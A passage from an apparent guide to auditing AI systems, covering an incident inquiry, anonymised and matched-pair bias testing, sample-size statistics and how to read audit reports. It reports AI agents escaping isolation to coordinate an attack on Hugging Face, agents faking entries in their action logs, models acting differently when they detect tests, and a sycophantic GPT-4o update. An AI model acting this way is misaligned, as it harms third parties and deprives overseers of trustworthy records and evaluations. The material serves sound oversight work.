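Without such powers, outsiders must negotiate access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues cite the outside inquiry that followed as an example of limited authority. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

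*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms all of this, but some of its details make the access look better. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited the investigators back twice. They spoke in depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as 1.2 million entries from the main message board. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either. The investigators took no payment, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond the redactions they marked.

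OpenAI still chose which data to hand over, so the investigators checked for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of the CV tool could similarly collect 100 rejection emails from applicants and look for each one in the employer's records.

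Even complete records can contain false entries. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the entries recording their actions. The cases found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the material, because three people could not have read it in six days. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

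The investigation was not an audit in the strict sense, because nobody judged whether OpenAI had met a standard. The agreement excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did, but more data would not have let them answer those questions.

### Three meanings of "anonymised testing"

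People use the term "anonymised testing" for three arrangements that solve different problems:

- **Hiding the tester** stops a company from giving the auditor special treatment. The tester might use an ordinary customer account or send in fictitious job applications.
- **Hiding the system's name or the test data** stops graders from favouring a brand they like, and vendors from preparing for the exact questions.
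- **Hiding the people in the data** protects their privacy, and can stop a tool or a reviewer from reacting to a name.

A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise "anonymised testing" when it has only removed the names from its own test CVs. It would still know who was testing the tool, when, and on what.

### Hiding the tester

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of why tests should be hard to recognise. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable equipment while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although it had met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that detected the laboratory test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then turned the emissions controls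 fully on. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More precise laboratory equipment would not have exposed it, because the cars did emit less in the laboratory.

A company can also recognise the person doing the testing. In 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials investigating the company and show them a version of its app with cars that didn't exist. AI models can behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody at the company intends it.

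A tester who wants to stay anonymous can open an ordinary account, pay with a card that doesn't carry the auditor's name, and spread the queries over several weeks. EU regulators can acquire products under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets them use that power remotely for AI systems.

Anonymous testers can't request documents or question staff. An auditor with a contract can also test anonymously, by sending the same CVs through its official access and through an unmarked account. If the scores differ by more than the tool's normal variation, the vendor should explain why.

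#### A matched-pair test

A hidden tester can use matched applications to look for discrimination. Suppose she sends the CV tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name:

| | Shortlisted under the second name | Rejected under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortlisted under the first name** | 300 | 70 |
| **Rejected under the first name** | 45 | 585 |

In 885 pairs the name made no difference, so those pairs don't show which name the tool prefers. The other 115 do. If the tool had no preference, each of them would be like a coin toss, and about 57 or 58 would favour the first name. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

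(70 − 45)² / (70 + 45) = 625 / 115 ≈ 5.4

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning a tool with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. A more cautious version of the formula subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.0 and a p-value of about 0.025.

The tool shortlisted 370 CVs under the first name and 345 under the second, an impact ratio of 0.93. The tool would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the name alone seems to have kept some applicants off the shortlist. The vendor can't explain the gap by qualifications, because they were identical. Matching the CVs also makes the test more sensitive. If the same totals had come from separate groups of 1,000 unrelated applicants, the p-value would have been about 0.24, and most auditors would have attributed the gap to chance.

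#### What matched pairs have found in language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design to test 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job adverts, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The newer models all showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates.

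Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training changed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but they had only one model from before 2024 to compare with. They also tested the models with their own short instruction, so a hiring product built on the same model might behave differently.

A matched pair gives a clear answer only if the tester knows what differs within it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. Five models each estimated a salary in two recruiter roles, and the male versions averaged 1% to 3% more in all ten combinations of model and role. The researchers then varied the cues separately on 300 CVs with four of the models. Phrases typically used for men raised the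 estimate in all eight combinations, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. A tester who measured only the overall gap could have attributed all of it to the names.

The way a tester asks the question also affects the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after they corrected for running so many tests. When the models ranked four candidates side by side, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any difference between groups, or larger.

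Vohra and Ravikiran also tried to disguise the test. They varied the quality of the candidates' qualifications, balancing them so that each race had strong and weak candidates equally often. When the models were asked in an open question what a request was for, their answers identified the plain version as a bias test 89% of the time and the disguised version only 2% of the time. A tester can therefore hide a test's purpose as well as her own identity, but she needs many more requests to separate the effect of a name from that of the qualifications.

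Names are also only one cue to a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A tool that ignores names might still react to a dialect or to membership of a society for Black engineers. An audit report should therefore state which cue the tester changed, and whether the tool scored candidates one at a time or ranked them together.

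### Hiding the test data or the system's name

The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software that vendors submit, running it on its own computers with photos it withholds from the vendors. Vendors can't train on those photos or quietly correct the results, and they don't have to reveal their source code. OpenAI, by contrast, had access to most of the questions in the math benchmark FrontierMath before it announced its score.

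A sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each score gives the vendor a hint about what the set contains, and a vendor that submits twenty versions can keep the one that happens to do best. The tester can limit how often a vendor submits and replace some of the data each year. Outsiders also have to trust the tester's choice of data, since they can't inspect it either.

It helps to hide from human graders which system produced the results. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare two AI answers and vote before they learn which models wrote them. But blind voting doesn't ensure that the public gets the same system that was tested. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released. An auditor can reduce this risk by buying the product as a customer would.

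The same method could work for the CV tool. Experienced recruiters could grade two shortlists for the same job, one from the tool and one from a colleague, without knowing which is which.

### Hiding the people in the data

An auditor who receives last year's applications doesn't need to know who the applicants were. The vendor can replace each name with a code and keep the key, which is called pseudonymisation. Anyone with the key can identify the applicants, so EU law still treats the codes as personal data. Anonymisation is supposed to make identification impossible for everyone, which is much harder. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, birth date and sex.

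CVs are particularly hard to anonymise because their wording can reveal an applicant's group even without a name. The CVs that Keita and colleagues used contained no names and, in nearly every case, no employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine language models detected demographic identity from the text of CVs without names.

An auditor could also remove details such as career breaks, universities and hobbies from the CVs. This would protect the applicants better, but bias often works through these details, so the CVs would be less likely to reveal how the tool treats applicants. It may be safer to leave the CVs intact and control who can read them.

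### Legal risk for outside testers

Most websites forbid fake accounts and automated queries in their terms of service, and an anonymous tester often needs both. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that some companies had used anti-hacking laws or civil lawsuits to stop outside auditors from gathering data.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the academics who audited pymetrics, asked a US federal court whether they would be committing a crime if they created fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In 2020 the judge held that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself violate the main federal anti-hacking law.

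A company can still close a tester's accounts, as Facebook did to the New York University researchers, or sue for breach of contract. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but the prospect of legal bills may deter small groups.

Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the 2019 follow-up to *Gender Shades*, proposed that the US create a board to certify outside auditors and that regulators arrange access to company data for them. She suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, because it can already demand information from companies. Certification would also help separate auditors from data thieves posing as researchers. But if it were the only legal way to gain access, it could shut out journalists and applicants' groups,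 who are often the first to suspect a problem. A law could instead protect anyone who collects no more data than the test needs, avoids damaging the service, and keeps other people's personal details private.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted academics get internal data from very large platforms to study risks to society. The AI Act gives them no similar right to examine a high-risk system such as the CV tool.

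### Systems that outsiders can't reach

Members of the public can't open an account on a police face-search system or on software that flags benefit claims for fraud. Frontier developers also use some models only in-house, including the main one in the Hugging Face attack. Anyone can partly test the CV tool by answering a job advert, but applicants see only an invitation or a rejection, which may reflect a recruiter's decision rather than the tool's score. Fictitious applications also take up recruiters' time and could push a real applicant off a shortlist.

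An outside tester can get around some of this by working with a customer. An employer that already uses the tool could run the matched CVs through its own account, without attaching them to a real vacancy, and see the scores. It would first need to check that its contract with the vendor allows such tests. When the customer is the police or a welfare agency, it may be reluctant to help, and the public then depends on a regulator with the power to demand access.

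### Sensitive data for bias testing

To compare how a tool treats two groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law makes this difficult for ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which are among the "special categories" of data that organisations may use only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias against women is easier to measure than bias against disabled people or ethnic minorities.

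The AI Act originally made an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. An employer can now use such data to check whether the CV tool disadvantages disabled applicants, instead of relying on the vendor. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the change does not require anyone to test.

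The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Matched pairs of invented applicants are a sensible place to start because they contain no real person's details. If those prove inadequate, the company must pseudonymise the real data, restrict who can see it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

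The new article does not mention auditors, and it bars "other parties" from accessing the data. This could keep out the outsider best placed to check the company's figures. A company might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but such an auditor would be less independent. It's also unclear how the bar fits with a notified body's right to full access to test data.

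The auditor could write the test and the company could run it on its own computers, so that only totals for each group leave the company. The auditor would need some assurance that the company ran the test as written.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can provide some of that assurance. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With the CV tool, it could work like this:

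1. The vendor publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, and the vendor can't later swap in another model that matches it.
2. The auditor then chooses the test CVs. If the vendor saw them earlier, it could prepare a model that did well on them.
3. The vendor runs the model and returns the selection rates, with a proof that the model behind the fingerprint produced them from those CVs.
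4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner, could do a similar job. The vendor puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test data, and only the agreed result comes out. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

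A valid proof would show that the vendor did the calculation correctly on the model it had committed to. The vendor could still use a different model for real applicants, unless it also had to attach a proof to each real decision. The proof also wouldn't show whether the test CVs resembled those of real applicants.

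## Judging how much the test results prove

Even an independent auditor with full access sees only a sample of what a system does. For example, a vendor might promise that its CV-scoring tool never takes religion into account. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's religion and get different scores every time the auditor submits them, the promise is false. But equal scores would not prove it true, however many pairs the auditor tested, because the next pair might get different scores.

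This asymmetry is greatest for rules that allow no exceptions. Many rules instead limit how often an error can happen. If a regulator allows one false match in 1,000 face searches, a single false match doesn't prove a violation, so the auditor has to estimate how often false matches happen.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

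(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the system could still plausibly fail once in 1,000 uses, or 10,000 times in ten million. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so the system might also never fail. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

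| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The first three figures come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. The last comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which also describes a way to reduce the number of tests needed. Engineers prove mathematically that a program is correct on most inputs and test only the rest. If the proof covers all but a millionth of what users will enter, 3,000 tests on the remainder without a failure are enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target. But this method requires an exact definition of a correct output, which nobody can give for a fair shortlist.

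*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety tests for language models. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A model that complied with 1 in 100 such requests would refuse all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that complied with 1 in 1,000 would refuse them all 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

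Kaur also shows that a run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. In 520 tests, it would fail about five times on average at the higher rate and between two and three times at the lower one. A run with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a single failure is about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should have failed more often. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher one. So for rare harms, auditors learn more from the failures they find than from the tests that pass.

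### Tests that repeat each other

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Auditors often break the first assumption to save work. They might write 120 basic test cases and produce 25 variants of each, for 3,000 tests. A tool that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others too, so the later variants add less information.

Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

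The auditor also has to decide what counts as one test. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts (1.2%) produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The rate per response also matters, because users receive individual responses, but the report does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

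Skilled testers adapt each attempt to the last one, so by Kaur's count an expert who tries a hundred ways to get past a model's safeguards has run only one trial. That trial may still be very informative. Suppose such an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

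An auditor can test how well a method works by trying it on a system with a known fault. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch the fault. The faulty system should resemble the one under audit, because a method can work better on one system than another. When Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies from the text of replies alone, the method's score ranged from 0.78 on one language model to 0.91 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

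### Is the hiring tool's gap real?

In the earlier example, the CV tool shortlisted 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%), an impact ratio of 0.73. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor first calculates the overall rate, 93/350 or 0.266, and then how much the gap would typically vary if the tool treated men and women alike:

√[0.266 × 0.734 × (1/200 + 1/150)] ≈ 0.048

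The observed gap is 0.08, so z = 0.08/0.048 ≈ 1.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. Most auditors call a gap statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. So although the tool misses the four-fifths guideline, the gap could be due to chance.

An auditor would be just as wrong to report that the tool is fair, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.06. The tool could be shortlisting women at about half the rate of men or slightly more often than men. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would be 5.3 and chance would no longer plausibly explain the difference.

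The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio under 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. A smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials can look at results from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, officials may infer adverse impact when it employs unusually few people from the group.

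These guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. New York City has its own requirement to calculate impact ratios, and auditors have to deal with small samples under any law.

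### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose the tool really shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, exactly at the four-fifths line. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of finding a significant gap needs this many people in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With only 200 men and 150 women, the auditor would detect the gap less than a quarter of the time, so a finding of no significant difference would be very little evidence that there is no gap.

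Splitting applicants by both sex and ethnicity requires a much larger pool. Five ethnic groups and two sexes make ten groups, so 855 people in each would require 8,550 applicants, even if the groups were all the same size. In practice, some are very small. If women from one ethnic group are 2% of applicants, comparing them with a much larger group takes roughly 430 of them, and so more than 21,000 applicants in total, while a pool of 350 would include only seven.

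With groups that small, even the rejection of every member may not prove that a tool disadvantages the group. If a tool rejects 70% of all applicants, it will reject all eight members of a group by chance nearly 6% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group the tool would have to reject, at different group sizes, before a test could detect a disadvantage.

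Medical datasets can also have too few patients per group to reliably detect gaps in model performance. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, audits needed between 8,000 and 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

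New York City lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can remove Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial applicants from the calculation, and recommends dropping the rule. A percentage is a poor cut-off because 2% of 350 applicants is 7 people, too few to analyse, while 2% of 500,000 is 10,000, which is enough.

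*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that when a group is too small to test, the auditor treat it as unresolved instead of cleared. The auditor can collect more data or combine similar groups. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor can also examine how the tool makes decisions, which features it uses, and what its makers documented. For the CV tool, finding that the model marks down degrees from tribal colleges would be useful evidence even if only four applicants had such a degree.

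Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one even if the tool treats everyone alike. The auditor can correct for this with a stricter cut-off, but then needs more people to detect a real gap.

Results close to a pass mark can also depend on technical details. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer stores each number. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already too close to call given the sample size changed, while none of the 43 clear verdicts did. If an auditor reports only "pass", readers can't tell whether the verdict was clear or too close to call.

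### From the test to real use

A large sample helps only if the auditor measures the right thing, on the right system, under realistic conditions.

#### A measure that misses the harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and user feedback were good.

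A trial with more users would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people liked the model's answers, but it would not have solved the problem of flattery, because people often like being flattered. A hiring audit has the same weakness if it measures who gets shortlisted when the complaint is that the tool can't identify good workers.

#### A test population unlike the real one

Amsterdam spent years developing a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. In a trial on past applications, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared.

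The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved the project that November.

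One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the city had not predicted it despite careful preparation and a test on past cases.

Tests of language models can also differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, since the tests are meant to imitate attackers. But nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with, so it's uncertain how well they imitate attackers.

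#### A model updated after the audit

OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o one day after it started, and began withdrawing it three days later. An audit from the week before the update would have described a model that most users no longer had. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same product name.

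Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An occasional thorough review may be enough for a company's governance, which changes slowly. A new release or a serious incident should trigger another review, and software can monitor the model's behaviour between reviews.

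Repeating a test usually costs much less than designing it. The vendor of the CV tool could run the same 1,000 pairs of CVs on every new version overnight. Deciding which updates require a new audit is harder. OpenAI concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

#### Components that pass alone and fail together

The same update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

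Software agents can interact in ways that are harder to foresee. An auditor who tested one of OpenAI's agents alone could not have seen how the agents would coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

Few researchers test for such interactions. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They also found papers, including one on software for detecting skin cancer, that present a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system.

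Safeguards, like auditors, can miss the same things. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of harmful requests get past both, but if the same wording fools both, up to 10% do. *R-BED* recommends assuming the worse figure unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

#### Users who follow or ignore the output

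A test of the CV tool shows which applicants it recommends, but recruiters decide whom to interview. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Employers therefore may not be able to rely on recruiters to correct a biased tool.

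People sometimes correct a tool, however. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff can overrule it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the staff's decisions reduced the gap between Black and White children in how often a report led to an investigation. The gap was 9%, but would have been 20% if staff had followed the program alone. An audit of the scores alone would have overstated the disparity that families experienced.

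An auditor has to watch human reviewers at work or examine their decisions to find out whether their review makes a system safer or less safe.

### Whether methods keep pace with frontier models

Evaluators doubt that their methods are ready for the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and think that no one today achieves more than the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

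Expectations of outside audits are rising. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view "extremely naive". Chiodo argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that even a million documents are useless unless the auditors can talk to staff.

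Models may also behave differently when someone tests them. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that frontier models adapt to who they think is asking, even when the task stays the same. Their answers tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies. The average effects were small. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

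If a model recognises tests and adopts one cautious policy for all of them, the auditor learns almost nothing more from a thousand clean results than from the first few. Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both may be right. An auditor probably needs to check the tests against samples of real use, while still using tests to look for failures that haven't happened yet.

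The company can also influence what the auditor sees by choosing which records, model version and staff to make available. Research on deliberate deception is less developed. Goyal and colleagues found that their simulated auditors could not spot substituted yes-or-no answers, and argue that a model's internal calculations are harder to fake convincingly. But the auditor needs good tools and many samples to notice an inconsistency, and nobody has shown that these methods would expose a frontier developer determined to deceive.

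### A reply to the sceptic

An audit this uncertain could be worse than none, because people may treat a pass as proof. CDT warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, and says New York City's hiring law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

But without an audit, the public usually has only the vendor's claims. Drug regulators also relied on limited evidence when they accepted small trials that happened to show no harm. After disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, they kept using trials but demanded larger ones planned in advance. Limited evidence about AI is also worth having if auditors state its limits, repeat the tests and learn from incidents.

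Stating a limit costs almost nothing. Instead of "no harmful outputs in 520 tests", an auditor can write that the failure rate under test conditions is probably below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A regulator can also decide beforehand how much evidence to require. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and for whom releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. If an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, the regulator should ask for this many clean, independent tests:

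| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

A regulator that can't get 92,097 tests should require other assurance, such as limits on who can use the model, or refuse permission.

Repeating an audit makes small samples more useful. An employer with 150 female applicants a year would reach 855 in just under six years. A vendor could reach that number much sooner by combining results from many employers that use the same version for similar jobs. The auditor should plan for repeated checks, though, because someone who looks at the totals every month and reacts to the first significant gap will raise too many false alarms. Statistical methods exist for repeated checks, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* finds that they need only a modestly larger sample.

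Incidents can reveal faults that tests are too small to find. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. In ten million uses it will fail about 10,000 times, and if users report just 1% of those failures, the company will receive about 100 reports. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, which should make the same fault harder to miss. Rejected applicants can seldom report a hiring tool's faults, so auditors have to look for those faults in employers' records.

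## Reading an audit report and acting on it

The CV tool's vendor will probably advertise its audit in a single line, such as "Independent auditors found no evidence of bias". That line could be true whether the auditors spent a year on the tool or three days on one test file. To know which, a buyer has to find six things in the report.

| What to find | A sentence that tells the buyer little | A sentence the buyer can use |
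|---|---|---|
| Object and version | "We audited the vendor's hiring platform" | "We tested version 4.2 of the scoring model in March, at the default cut-off" |
| Criteria | "The tool follows best practice" | "In each job, women's selection rate had to be at least 0.8 of men's, a threshold the vendor proposed" |
| Access | "The vendor cooperated fully" | "We submitted 1,000 pairs of CVs and read 20 test records, but the vendor refused us its training data" |
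| Exclusions | "The audit had a defined scope" | "We did not test for disability bias, or examine versions adapted for single employers" |
| Level of assurance | "We are confident in our findings" | "We give limited assurance" |
| Reservations | "Results may vary" | "Only 41 applicants were over 60, so we reached no conclusion about them" |

An employer that uses version 5.0, or a stricter cut-off, can see from the last column that the audit did not cover its case.

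The object is the easiest of the six to get wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved product while a riskier one runs elsewhere. They also point out that the same model can behave differently with other instructions, filters or tools. A vendor's demonstration account might have a filter that most customers have switched off, so testing the same model isn't enough.

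Exclusions and reservations often come late in a report, in the methods section or an appendix. It helps to read them first and then rewrite the conclusion to include them. "No evidence of bias" might become "no evidence of bias against women among applicants under 60 in one version of the system".

### A short example

Even a report of a few paragraphs can contain most of this. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, summarised its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). It tested whether the model could automate research and development. METR worked from outside, through a developer API, and got a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

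METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

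The reservations matter as much as that conclusion. METR's tasks were not hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. This was an evaluation, so it had no pass mark. It also covered only what the model could do, so it did not show how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

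A reader should also check who had final say over the text. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it worked without payment and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

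### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have two standard levels of assurance, and AI auditors have started to borrow them.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor collects enough evidence to state a conclusion directly: "In our opinion, the vendor tested every release for bias, in all material respects." "Material" means that the auditor ignores errors too small to affect a reader's decision. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and is the level expected in the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts.

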